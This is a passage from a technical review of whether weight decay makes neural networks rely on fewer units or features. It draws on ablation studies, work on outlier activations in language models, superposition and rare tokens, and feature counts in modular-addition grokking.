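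Removing units at random can't replace this ranking. Suppose a layer has 100 units. In one network, ten units contribute equally to the output and the other 90 contribute nothing. In another, all 100 contribute equally. Removing 50 units at random takes away half of the total contribution on average in both networks, but the amount varies between draws only in the first, typically from 35% to 65%. Removing the ten most influential units takes away the entire contribution in the first network and a tenth of it in the second.

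The result could also contradict the common claim. Suppose strong decay leaves 100 of a layer's 500 units active, all equally important, while a weakly decayed network relies equally on all 500. Removing the top 100 units from each would eliminate the layer's entire contribution in the strongly decayed network but only a fifth of it in the other. This is a realistic possibility, since Mehta and colleagues found that Adam with an L2 penalty left 70% of filters inactive.

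### Random removal and memorisation

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, used ablation curves to compare networks that memorise with networks that generalise. They shuffled some of the labels in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so that a network could fit those images only by memorising them. They measured accuracy on the training data as they set more units to zero in random order. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than those trained on the true labels, although a larger share of shuffled labels didn't always make the effect larger. Adding random noise to every unit gave the same result on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

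Morcos and colleagues describe the memorising networks as more reliant on single directions. They explain that memorising many unrelated labels takes up more of a network's capacity, so a randomly chosen unit is more likely to be necessary. A steep curve under random removal therefore suggests that the network has few spare units, but it could still rely on all its units evenly rather than on a small number of them.

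The pattern also appeared when Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10 with unshuffled labels, varying only the initial weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five networks that did best on new images withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst. Across 96 combinations of learning rate and batch size, the area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.91 with test accuracy.

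They didn't report a test of weight decay. If decay reduces memorisation, their results suggest it should also make a network more robust to having units removed at random. But that would be an inference about redundancy, and we could conclude little from it about whether a few units dominate.

Morcos and colleagues did test two other techniques that affect generalisation. One of them, dropout, switches off a random fraction of units at each training step. Networks trained on shuffled labels with dropout of 10%, 20% or 30% kept their accuracy until roughly that fraction of units had been removed, then lost it quickly. The researchers suggest that such a network makes just enough copies of its information to withstand the dropout it was trained with. Networks trained on true labels were about equally robust to removal at all three dropout rates.

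Convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with batch normalisation were consistently more robust to having units removed than those trained without it. A study of weight decay therefore has to keep normalisation the same at every decay strength λ.

Morcos and colleagues also found that units that respond strongly to one class and weakly to all others are not necessarily influential, although this selectivity makes them look important. The rank correlation between selectivity and the damage from removing a unit was only 0.10 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.43, meaning that removing more selective units tended to do less damage.

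### Removing units in ranked order

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) followed up on this result in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Some networks had no regularisation, and others had weight decay (a coupled L2 penalty with λ = 0.0001), dropout, or dropout with batch normalisation. The results are averages over 50 networks per setting, or 35 for CIFAR-10.

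Researchers ranked units by measures such as mutual information, which is how much knowing whether a unit is on or off helps predict the class, then removed units from the top or bottom of the ranking. When they ranked units from all layers together, removing the least informative units did more harm than removing units at random. The extra harm was mild with L2 regularization and severe with dropout.

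This happened because units in early layers individually carry little information about the class, but later layers depend on them. When Amjad and colleagues ranked units within each layer instead, removing the most informative ones generally did the most damage in networks with ReLU units. The relationship was unclear in networks trained with batch normalisation. A comparison across values of λ should therefore rank units within each layer, since weight decay could change how importance is divided between layers.

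The effect of removing units differed sharply between two layers of one CIFAR-10 network. The third hidden layer had 250 units, of which about 70 appeared to be active. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify, while removing all the others had a negligible effect. The fourth hidden layer had 500 units, and the network failed completely only after about 250 of the highest-ranked were removed. Yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy. This gap is a sign of redundancy, because the layer held more informative units than it needed.

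In the networks trained on FashionMNIST with L2 regularization, removing the 50 lowest-ranked of the 100 units in the second hidden layer also had a negligible effect. Amjad and colleagues think this was because many of the units were redundant, since most were individually informative.

These experiments can't show whether more weight decay makes a network rely more evenly on its units. Amjad and colleagues used only one strength of L2, and they trained for 8 to 30 epochs (passes through the training data) depending on the data set and regulariser. They left a detailed comparison of regularisers to future work.

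Overall accuracy can change little even when a network becomes much worse at recognizing one class. In one study, removing the ten units in an AlexNet layer that were most informative about a class lowered the detection rate for that class by more than 40% on average, but had only a small effect on overall accuracy. A network could therefore rely on many units overall but only a few for each class.

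### Duplicated units in wide networks

Doimo and colleagues studied the last hidden layer of wide classifiers. They kept a random subset of its units, set the rest to zero and measured the error without retraining, using 500 random subsets of each size. They compared these errors with that of an ensemble, which combined the predictions of 20 separately trained copies of the widest network. The ensemble's error served as an estimate of the lowest error that extra width could achieve.

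Surprisingly small subsets could still classify nearly all the training images correctly. The table's last column gives the intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many coordinates it takes to describe the layer's activations.

| Task | Units in the last hidden layer | Random units needed to fit the training data | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, odd or even digit | 512 | About 50 | 2 |
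| CIFAR-10 | 512 | About 100 | 12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | About 200 | 14 |

Above these sizes, the subset's extra test error compared with the ensemble fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of units, so quadrupling the units halved it. Averaging independent measurements reduces noise at the same rate, so Doimo and colleagues concluded that the added units were noisy copies of features the subset already contained.

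They checked this with linear regression, predicting all the layer's activations from those in the subset. With a large enough subset, the predictions were almost perfect and the errors were nearly uncorrelated between units. Smaller subsets left larger, correlated errors, which indicates that these subsets were missing features the other units shared.

Doimo and colleagues call a subset that passes these tests a clone. Almost any random selection of units of the right size qualifies, so clones are not fixed groups. The units in a clone differ from one another, unlike the ten copies of a brightness signal. On CIFAR-10, about 100 units together hold the information, and the layer can hold about five non-overlapping clones.

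### Clones with and without weight decay

All the networks with clones had weight decay, and the clones formed without dropout. Doimo and colleagues used a small grid search to choose λ = 0.0005 for the CIFAR-10 networks. They used SGD with momentum and randomly flipped and cropped the training images. Some of the narrower networks also had label smoothing, which makes the target labels less certain, but the wide networks in the table for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 did not.

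When the same wide CIFAR-10 network was trained without weight decay, the square-root pattern disappeared. The errors left by the regression also stayed correlated throughout training, whereas with decay the correlations gradually faded. A second architecture, DenseNet40, gave similar results. Without decay, its extra error fell faster than the square-root rule predicts as the subset grew, so removing half of the units multiplied the extra error by more than 1.4.

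This is the closest to direct support for the common claim. With weight decay, the last hidden layer spread its information over enough units that it could tolerate losing most of them at random. But the intrinsic dimension was only 12 on CIFAR-10, so the units redundantly encoded a small amount of information.

The experiment also doesn't show what happens when the most influential units are removed. Its 100 randomly chosen units are a fair sample of the layer, unlike the 100 that would remain after removing the 400 most influential. If a few units in each clone were much more important than the rest, removing units in order of influence could do far more damage than removing them at random. Doimo and colleagues compared only one decay strength with none, so their results don't show whether redundancy keeps increasing with λ.

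Doimo's thesis, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (dated 2022 but released in 2025), gives more detail on when the clones form in these experiments. The CIFAR-10 network fitted its training data after about 160 of 200 epochs. Over roughly the next 20 epochs, random subsets of 128 and 256 units also reached zero training error, and the test error fell from 4.8% to 3.9%. This fits the idea that decay keeps changing the network after it has fitted the data. But the learning rate was also falling towards zero during these epochs, so the timing alone doesn't identify decay as the cause.

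The number of units in a clone depends on the architecture as well as the task. In the usual DenseNet40, a clone on CIFAR-10 needed about 350 units. When Doimo and colleagues narrowed the last hidden layer to 128 units and left the other layers wide, 16 random units were enough to fit the training data with an error below 0.5%. Widening only the last layer of a narrow network didn't lower its test error, so a wide final layer alone isn't enough to create useful redundancy.

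On ImageNet, clones didn't form even in a network with 8,192 units in its last hidden layer. A random half of those units couldn't reconstruct the rest the way the subsets did on CIFAR-10. Doimo and colleagues attribute this to the network's training error, which was still about 8%. But the ImageNet networks also had much weaker decay (λ = 0.00004). Their learning rate was higher, but the product of the peak learning rate and λ was still about a third of that on CIFAR-10. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effects of training error and decay.

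### Importance of input coordinates

In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) varied the strength of weight decay and measured the importance of input coordinates rather than units. They used Shapley values, which average the change in a model's output when a coordinate is added to different sets of other coordinates. With stronger decay, small changes to the input changed these values less, both on a table of wine measurements and on images.

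The reason is that decay limits how quickly the output can change. Let L be the largest possible change in output per unit of change in the input. For Shapley values that replace missing coordinates with fixed numbers, Lin and colleagues proved that

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ 2√d × L × ‖x − x′‖

where φ(x) is the list of importances for input x, and d is the number of coordinates. Smaller weights lower an upper limit on L, because L can't exceed the product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices (for the usual activation functions).

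More stable importances are not necessarily more evenly spread. If every output halved, L and all the Shapley values would also halve, but the participation ratio of the Shapley values would stay the same. Lin and colleagues measured only stability. Computing the participation ratio of the same Shapley values at each λ would be a simple test of the textbook claim on input coordinates.

### Whether large weights are the important ones

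Weight decay acts on the size of weights, but a histogram with a few large weights suggests concentrated reliance only if larger weights matter more. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, tested how well size predicts importance in three image classifiers. They use "neuron" to mean a single weight, so removing one cuts a single connection and leaves the rest of the unit in place.

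Researchers ranked all the weights in a network by absolute value, then by how much accuracy changed when each was set to zero. On CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the top 10% of the two rankings overlapped by at most about 25%. Two unrelated rankings would overlap by about 10%, so a weight's size gave some indication of its importance, but most of the important weights were not among the largest. On a set of images of futures prices, the overlap was 42%.

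The low overlap is partly due to noise. Removing one weight from a network with millions of them barely changes its accuracy, so the ranking by importance is unreliable. Chen and colleagues say this part of their analysis is most reliable for LeNet, the smallest of the three networks.

Changing many weights at once gave clearer results. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adding the same small number to the largest tenth of the weights lowered accuracy by 45 percentage points. The same change lowered accuracy by 6 points when applied to a random tenth and by 1 point when applied to the smallest tenth.

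They then set a tenth of the weights to zero, kept them there and retrained the rest for 20 epochs. The networks recovered from the loss of any tenth except the largest. When they divided the largest tenth into narrower bands, only the removal of weights near the top 0.1% caused lasting damage in the two ResNets. (The size of the damage is unclear. The abstract puts the loss at 10–20%, while the results section says that both ResNets stayed near chance on CIFAR-10.)

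A very small set of large weights may therefore be essential, while most other large weights are replaceable. But these rankings rank weights from all layers together. In a ResNet, doubling all the weights that feed a batch-normalised layer moves them up the ranking without changing the predictions. The top 0.1% could therefore come mostly from one small layer with large weights.

Chen and colleagues didn't vary λ, but their results suggest that a flatter distribution of weights under strong decay would be weak evidence that the network relies on its units more evenly. Testing this would still require an ablation study at each λ.

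### Outlier dimensions in language models

In some large language models, a few hidden units, called outlier dimensions, have far larger activations than the rest. This looks like an extreme case of relying on few features, and weight decay affects how serious a problem these units are.

Extreme activations cause problems in quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. An 8-bit scheme rounds each activation to one of about 255 evenly spaced values, and the largest activation sets the spacing. If the largest is 3, the spacing is about 0.02, and an activation of 0.2 stays almost unchanged. If one outlier reaches 60, the spacing is about 0.47, so 0.2 rounds to zero, and the information in many ordinary units can be lost.

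Earlier work had treated outliers as emerging once models exceed about 6 billion parameters. In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) tested whether training choices were responsible instead. They trained 6-billion-parameter models from scratch with AdamW, keeping the architecture the same and changing one setting at a time. For weight decay, they tried λ values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1.

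In models trained for up to 75,000 steps, rounding both weights and activations to 8 bits lowered average performance on eight language tasks by 1.36% at a weight decay (λ) of 0.001 and by 0.09% at 0.1. The models had performed similarly before rounding, so better training alone doesn't explain the difference.

The lowest setting may have been close to no decay. Under the PyTorch convention, with an illustrative constant learning rate of 0.0001, a λ of 0.001 would shrink a weight by less than 1% over 75,000 steps, while a λ of 0.1 would shrink it by just over half.

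Limiting the size of gradients also made the models more robust to rounding and partly made up for weak decay, while more dropout made them less robust. Ahmadian and colleagues then trained a 52-billion-parameter model with λ = 0.1, limited gradients and no dropout. It lost only about 0.25% after rounding, so harmful outliers aren't inevitable at large scale.

This experiment agrees with the common claim in one respect, because weaker decay made the models more vulnerable to the rounding errors that outliers cause. However, rounding mostly damages the small activations around an outlier, so sensitivity to rounding doesn't measure how much a model relies on the outlier units. A large loss could mean that the model relied on the many ordinary units.

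### Whether uniform decay is enough

In *S²D*, Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary weight decay does not target outliers well. They studied three image encoders, CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2, which turn pictures into activations that other models can use. Outliers were more severe in the encoders with more extensive pretraining.

They traced the outliers to directions in the weight matrices. A layer's output can be no larger than its input multiplied by the largest singular value of its weight matrix, so a large singular value makes extreme activations possible. For the largest activation in a layer, they calculated the share contributed by the direction with the largest singular value.

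| Encoder | Layer 1 | Layer 5 | Layer 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 8% | 5% | 18% |
| SigLIP | 1% | 3% | 14% |
| SigLIP2 | 2% | 93% | 88% |

In two of the SigLIP2 layers, a single direction produced nearly all of the most extreme activation. It contributed almost nothing in layer 1, so one direction does not dominate throughout the network. The three encoders differ in other ways besides training length, so the cause of the trend is uncertain.

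An L2 penalty equals λ/2 times the sum of the squared singular values, so it shrinks every direction by the same fraction per step. Chavan and colleagues instead raise the singular values to a higher power:

λ/(n + 1) × Σ σᵢⁿ⁺¹, with n > 1

With n = 2, the fraction removed per step is proportional to the singular value, so a singular value of 10 loses ten times the fraction that a singular value of 1 does. The penalty is applied during fine-tuning, and only to the dominant directions in layers where a few directions dominate. It improved ImageNet accuracy after 4-bit quantisation by up to 7%.

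The two studies are compatible because they tested different conditions. Ahmadian and colleagues showed that uniform decay from the start of training, together with other suitable settings, can be enough for 8-bit language models. Chavan and colleagues worked with image encoders that already had outliers, and with 4-bit numbers, which leave much less room for outliers.

Chavan and colleagues report that the selective penalty greatly reduced the outliers while maintaining accuracy, so the fine-tuned networks didn't need such extreme activations. The networks may still have needed the units that produced them, because a smaller activation can still carry the information that removing the unit would destroy.

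## Whether rare features are kept and whether each gets its own unit

A classifier can only rely on a feature that it represents. Many features of real data, such as unusual words, are rare, and weight decay affects whether a network keeps them. It also affects whether each feature gets its own unit or several features share the same units.

"Features" here means learned concepts. In the toy experiments, researchers know the concepts in advance because they generated the data. In the text experiments, each token counts as a feature.

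### Two features in one dimension

With superposition, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, but with some errors. Suppose a layer has one dimension, h, and has to store two features with non-negative values f₁ and f₂. It can store h = f₁ − f₂, and the next layer can read the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If f₁ is 0.8 and f₂ is 0, the readings are 0.8 and 0, which are correct. If f₁ is 0.8 and f₂ is 0.5, then h is 0.3 and the readings are 0.3 and 0, so both are wrong.

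These errors are rare when the features are rare. If each of two features is independently present in 1% of inputs, both are present in one input in 10,000. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that this depends on the ReLU. A linear readout would leave at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features were.

The layer could instead use its one dimension for f₁ alone and ignore f₂. Storing f₂ as well takes extra weights, so weight decay pushes the layer toward ignoring f₂.

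### A toy model with 1,000 features

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tested this on a small network that compresses n features into m dimensions and then reconstructs them:

h = Wᵀx, y = ReLU(Wh + b)

Feature i is present with probability pᵢ and, when present, has a random value between 0 and 2. Training minimises the squared difference between the reconstruction y and the input x. Each row of W is the direction that represents one feature. The model represents a feature well if its row has a norm near 1, and not at all if the row is all zeros. Liu and colleagues found that the norms clustered near 0 and 1, so they counted a feature as represented if its norm was above 1/2.

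The experiments used 1,000 features, between 10 and 100 dimensions, and ten evenly spaced decay settings from −1 to 1. The optimiser was a modified AdamW in which positive settings shrank the weights as usual and negative settings pushed the norm of each row towards 1.

With negative weight decay, the networks represented nearly all the features, using overlapping directions. As weight decay increased, the share of represented features fell towards m/n. A network with 100 dimensions then kept roughly the 100 most frequent features and lost the other 900. Weight decay had this effect whether all features were equally common or a few were much more common than the rest. In larger networks with 10,240 features, a λ of 0.1 was enough to reduce the number of represented features to about m.

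Most of the "small" decay values in this result are therefore negative, so they push weights away from zero. The ten evenly spaced values from −1 to 1 don't include zero, so the experiment doesn't show how many features a network would keep without weight decay.

The networks came closest to representing exactly the top m features, without overlap, at a weight decay of about λ = 0.5. Stronger decay removed features that the networks still had room for.

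When decay is positive, the loss is roughly 4/3 times the total frequency of the lost features. How much these features add to the loss depends on how unequal the frequencies are. Liu and colleagues made the frequency of the i-th most common feature proportional to 1/iᵃ and varied a from 0 to 2. The table shows what a network would lose if it kept only the 100 most common of 1,000 features.

| Exponent a | Features lost | Share of all feature occurrences lost |
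|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal frequencies) | 900 | 90% |
| 1 (similar to words in a language) | 900 | 31% |
| 2 | 900 | 0.5% |

With very unequal frequencies, a network can lose 90% of its features while its average loss barely changes.

Rare features are also at a disadvantage when a network represents every feature. With negative weight decay, the most frequent features had norms above 1 and nearly perpendicular directions, while rarer ones had norms slightly below 1 and overlapped more. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which generalises this theory, finds that the loss falls as feature frequencies become more unequal, because the representation adapts to those frequencies.

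It is unclear how far the toy model applies to language models. Liu and colleagues examined the output matrices of four language model families, including GPT-2 and Pythia, treating each token as a feature. Every token had a vector well away from zero, although there were far more tokens than dimensions. These models therefore represent all their tokens even though nothing pushes the vectors towards a norm of 1. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reason may be the cross-entropy loss, which rewards giving wrong tokens a low probability. A token's vector has to be nonzero to point away from the contexts where that token is wrong. They expect weight decay to suppress superposition in language models, but this remains untested.

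*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports that stronger weight decay packs the solutions to several tasks more tightly into a few directions of weight space. The paper calls this denser superposition, which is a different sense of the word from the one used in this section.

### Why rare features are at a disadvantage

As in Mehta and colleagues' explanation of inactive filters, the data only support a feature's weights when the feature is present, whereas decay shrinks them at every step. In Liu and colleagues' network, take a feature that is present with probability p and whose direction overlaps with no other. If its row has norm r and the bias is zero, the network reconstructs r² times the true value. With a coupled L2 penalty, this feature's part of the loss is

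(4/3)p(1 − r²)² + (λ/2)r²

The minimum is at r² = 1 − 3λ/(16p), or at zero if this expression is negative. With λ = 0.01, a feature present in 1% of inputs has a norm of 0.90, and one present in 0.2% has a norm of 0.25. The network drops any feature present in less than about 0.19% of inputs. The cut-off is sharp because the signal passes through W twice, and weight decay on two layers acts like an L1 penalty.

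Adam's rescaling of gradients makes up for much of this disadvantage. In *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches*, Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026) simulated single weights under decoupled decay with λ = 0.1 and varied how often each weight received a random gradient. Weights with a gradient at every step settled at 0.98 times the size predicted by Kosson and colleagues' calculation, √(α/(2λ)). Weights with a gradient on only 1% of steps were still about half as large, settling at 0.50 times the predicted size.

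Nakatsuka and Kubo then trained small language models and measured the input embedding table, which holds one row of numbers for each token. When weight decay applied to the table, the rows of frequent tokens were 0.96 to 0.99 times the predicted size, compared with 0.69 for tokens of intermediate frequency and 0.36 for rare ones. Rows of tokens that never occurred in the training text shrank to zero.

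*TIDE* (2026) gives the example of a token that occurs once in about 120 million tokens. With 16,384 tokens per batch, it would appear in roughly one batch in 7,400. At a learning rate of 0.0004 and a λ of 0.1, weight decay would shrink its row by about a quarter between appearances.

A model can still use a token whose row in the input table is small, because later layers can amplify it. Decaying the table raised the overall loss of Nakatsuka and Kubo's models by 0.04 to 0.06, but that is an average over all tokens and doesn't show whether rare ones were responsible. Some language models, such as OLMo 2, are trained without decay on the input table, which avoids the issue, although the stated reason for OLMo 2 was stable training.

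### Rare words in language models

Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024), in *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, directly measured how weight decay affects rare tokens. They trained four language models with between 270 million and 3 billion parameters on film reviews, using AdamW and λ values from 0 to 2. They compared the usual average loss, which weights common tokens more heavily because they occur more often, with a balanced loss that weights every token in the vocabulary equally.

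| λ | Average training loss | Balanced training loss | Accuracy per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.066 | 98.80% |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.070 | 98.78% |
| 0.3 | 0.054 | 0.078 | 98.78% |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.090 | 98.76% |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.163 | 98.71% |

The balanced loss was almost 150% higher at λ = 1 than at λ = 0, and the average loss was a third higher. Loss rose sharply on tokens that occurred one to three times in the training data but hardly changed on the most common ones. At λ = 0.1, a common choice for language models, both losses were close to their values without decay. This may be partly because the learning rate was only 0.00005. If the learning rate fell to zero by the end of the 10,000 steps, decay at λ = 0.1 would have shrunk an otherwise unchanged weight by only about 2.5%.

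These are losses on the training text, which the models had nearly memorised. Accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points, so strong decay mostly made the models less confident about rare tokens they still predicted correctly. For a word that occurs once, a low training loss means the model has memorised one sentence. Losing some of that confidence might not matter on new text, but Pinto and colleagues didn't report testing this.

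They also offer a theoretical explanation, based on a simplified model in which training can choose the last layer's activations freely. With a penalty of strength λ on both the activations and the last layer's weights, the best solution ignores any token that occurs at most about

λ²N²

times among N training examples. Doubling λ therefore quadruples the cut-off. However, the result assumes at least as many dimensions as tokens, which rules out superposition. Real language models have far fewer dimensions than tokens.

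Weight decay can also harm features that aren't rare. Pinto and colleagues cite earlier work in which stronger decay caused ResNet-50, an image classifier, to neglect certain ImageNet classes, even though those classes differ little in frequency.

### The optimiser's own bias against rare words

Kar (2026) argues in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* that Adam can underestimate the probability of rare tokens even without weight decay. Most training steps lower a rare token's score slightly, and the few steps where the token is the right answer raise it a lot. With SGD, these changes balance when the predicted probability matches the token's true frequency. Adam divides each change by a running estimate of gradient size, which is largest just after the token appears. This shrinks the increases and, once the estimate has fallen, magnifies the decreases.

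For a token that appears at regular intervals, Kar calculated where RMSProp, a version of Adam without momentum, settles. The predicted probability is the true frequency multiplied by about

κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1))

where κ is the number of steps between appearances times 1 − β₂. With β₂ = 0.95 and an appearance every 100 steps, κ is 5 and the token gets only 22% of the probability it should.

Kar also trained a small language model on artificial text with known probabilities. With β₂ = 0.95, the model trained with Adam predicted rare tokens at about 7% of their true frequency (geometric mean). With AdamW at λ = 0.1, the figure was about 11%, and the predictions were also closer to the true probabilities overall. Decay helped rare tokens slightly here, the opposite of what Pinto and colleagues found. A likely reason is that decay shrinks the output weights, which pulls very low scores back towards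 zero. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and a score of zero still gives a token some probability.

Kar tested only one decay strength, and it had a much smaller effect than changing β₂ to 0.999, which nearly eliminated Adam's bias. That bias can't by itself explain Pinto and colleagues' result, because they used the same optimiser at every λ. But someone comparing AdamW with SGD could easily confuse the effects of the optimiser and weight decay.

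### One feature per unit

A network can keep every feature and still mix them across its units. Suppose two units carry f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂. Each unit responds to both features, but the features have perpendicular directions, so there is no superposition and a later layer can recover both exactly.

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, tested whether weight decay separates features in this situation. They generated data from five non-negative features, scrambled these with a fixed network, and trained a second network to sort the results into 100 classes. The second network had a layer of five ReLU units just before its output, so it had exactly one unit available per feature.

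The alignment score measures how well single units match single features. It pairs each unit with a different feature so that the correlations within the pairs are as high as possible, then averages those correlations. A score of 1 means that every unit matches one feature, up to a change of scale. For two independent features with equal variance, units that compute f₁ + 0.5f₂ and f₂ + 0.5f₁ would score 0.89.

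Zhou and Klindt trained ten networks at each decay strength for a million steps and counted a run as successful if it reached a score of 0.90.

| λ | Successful runs | Median final score | Median steps to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 10 | 0.878 | 640,000 |
| 0.003 | 7 of 10 | 0.946 | 569,000 |
| 0.01 | 9 of 10 | 0.993 | 297,000 |
| 0.03 | 10 of 10 | 0.987 | 133,500 |

Decay changed only how the features were arranged. The networks trained without it kept all five features, and a linear readout could recover them almost perfectly from the networks' units, with a score near 0.999.

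This kind of concentration differs from the one in the common claim about weight decay. Each feature becomes concentrated on one unit, but the network doesn't rely on fewer features. For example, if two units carry f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂, giving each feature its own unit reduces the participation ratio over the units that carry f₁ from 2 to 1, but the network still uses both features.

Zhou and Klindt's explanation is that mixing non-negative features takes larger activations. Suppose f₁ and f₂ are independent and exponentially distributed with mean 1. A unit carrying f₁ has a mean squared activation of 2. A unit carrying (f₁ + f₂)/√2 has the same variance but a mean squared activation of 3, because the product of two non-negative features is positive on average. They proved that when there are as many units as features and the variance within classes is fixed, the solution with the smallest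 activations has one feature per unit.

However, the proof doesn't fully explain the experiment, because it concerns the size of activations, while decay acts on weights. It also requires non-negative features. When Zhou and Klindt randomly flipped the signs of half the feature values, the alignment score fell to 0.049, even with λ = 0.03. The ReLU mattered less, since networks with linear units still scored 0.968 at that λ.

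Decay doesn't always favour single-feature units. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, 2022) trained networks to recover 512 features from 64 inputs. With 1,024 hidden units, networks with the same loss ranged from mostly mixed units to mostly single-feature ones, depending on the learning rate. Starting with negative biases reliably produced single-feature units. On a harder task, where the network had to output absolute values, negative starting biases produced them only with a high learning rate or less weight decay.

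In those runs, decay applied only to the biases, to raise them slowly until the units became active. Jermyn and colleagues think the harder task needed more time in the range of negative biases that leads to single-feature units, and strong decay shortened that time. The result therefore doesn't contradict Zhou and Klindt's.

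## Modular addition, where the features can be counted

The features a network can use for modular addition form a short, known list, and each is enough, in principle, to solve the task. Researchers can therefore count how many of them a network keeps at different strengths of weight decay λ. They can't do this for an image classifier, because nobody can list every feature it might use.

"Features" here means learned concepts, which in this task are rotations at different frequencies. Some experiments instead count the directions or units that carry these features. For AdamW, λ follows the PyTorch convention.

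### Rotations at different frequencies

Modular addition wraps around, as hours do on a clock. Modulo 53, for example, 30 + 40 is 17, because 70 is 17 more than 53. The network receives two whole numbers a and b, each below a prime number p, and chooses the answer from p labels. Researchers train the network on some of the p² possible pairs (2,809 for p = 53) and test it on the rest.

Networks that learn the rule arrange the numbers in circles. At frequency k, the number t sits at an angle of 2πkt/p. Adding the angles of a and b gives the angle of the answer, so the network can score each label c by

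cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The score is 1 for the correct label and lower for all others. Frequencies k and p − k trace the same circle in opposite directions, which leaves (p − 1)/2 distinct frequencies, or 26 for p = 53. Each frequency takes up two directions in the network's activations, one for its sine and one for its cosine.

Because p is prime, a single frequency can tell all the labels apart, but only by a small margin. With p = 53, the highest-scoring wrong labels score 0.993, compared with 1 for the correct label. Adding the scores from several frequencies separates the labels better, since labels that are close together on one frequency's circle can be far apart on another's.

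### Grokking

Networks trained on this task often show grokking, in which test accuracy rises long after training accuracy has reached 100%. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) credits the first report to Power and colleagues in 2022, who found weight decay essential. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that reached 100% training accuracy after about 100 epochs but passed 95% test accuracy only after 1,220 to 1,450 epochs, depending on the random seed.

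Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, explain why decay keeps changing the features after the network has fitted its training data. A coupled L2 penalty never lets the outputs match the targets exactly. For a network with one hidden layer and squared loss, the fraction of a target component that stays unfitted is

2λ/(Λ + 2λ)

where Λ measures how readily training can change the output along that component, and λ is rescaled to match the units of the loss. As in ridge regression, the weakly represented components keep the largest relative errors. Here, these errors also make the matching features grow.

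This growth takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(αλ), where α is the learning rate. Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 networks on addition modulo 23 with different values of α and λ, and the time to generalise followed this rule. Networks with very little decay were still memorising after 24,000 updates, and those with too much could not fit the training data. The timing alone doesn't prove that features are growing, since linear models with fixed features can follow the same rule.

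### Fewer frequencies as decay rises

In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) counted how many of the 29 possible frequencies survive training when p = 59. Each number had an embedding, a list of 128 trainable values, and the network passed the embeddings of a and b through two hidden layers of 100 units. They trained the network with AdamW for 30,000 steps and measured the strength of each frequency in the embedding.

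With no weight decay, all the frequencies remained, but the network failed to generalise. As weight decay λ increased, the number of remaining frequencies gradually fell. At the default λ of 0.5, only three to five remained.

The result at λ = 0 is weak evidence of how many frequencies the network relies on. A random embedding contains every frequency at a similar strength before training starts, and without decay nothing removes the ones the network doesn't use. At λ = 0.5 and the experiment's learning rate of 0.01, decay would shrink an unused frequency to 0.7% of its starting amplitude within 1,000 steps. Much of the drop in the count could therefore come from decay removing initial noise, as in Krogh and Hertz's linear networks.

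Ding and colleagues also tested the surviving frequencies by removing the others. One frequency could not solve the task and two left a high loss, but three brought the loss close to zero, so these trained networks relied on several frequencies. But when the researchers trained a network whose embedding initially contained only the two strongest surviving frequencies, it reached a very low loss with those two, so the task does not require the third frequency that training had produced.

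Which frequencies survived depended partly on the random initialization. The correlation between a frequency's initial strength and its survival rate was 0.85. Networks with larger embeddings kept more frequencies.

### More redundancy after grokking

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, found that continued decay can have the opposite effect. Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers on addition modulo 53, using AdamW with weight decay λ = 1. All three had grokked by epoch 800. At epoch 900, Schiffman made two copies of each network, switched decay off in one and left it on in the other, and trained both until epoch 20,000.

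Schiffman ranked directions in the second layer's activations by combining how much they varied with how strongly the output depended on them, then ran two ablation tests. The first counted how many top directions were enough to preserve accuracy without the rest. The second counted how many top directions Schiffman had to remove to bring accuracy down to near chance. If the network has spare copies of its solution, the second number is larger than the first. At epoch 2,000, the averages were 10 and 18.

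The subspace that passed both tests grew from about 15 to about 50 directions when weight decay was left on, but stayed compact when it was switched off. The number of sufficient directions stayed stable as the subspace grew, so the added directions were redundant, much like the duplicated units that Doimo and colleagues found in image classifiers.

Some of the largest counts are artefacts. The output has 53 labels, so at most 53 directions can have a nonzero score in Schiffman's ranking, but 30% of the measurements after epoch 7,000 exceeded 53.

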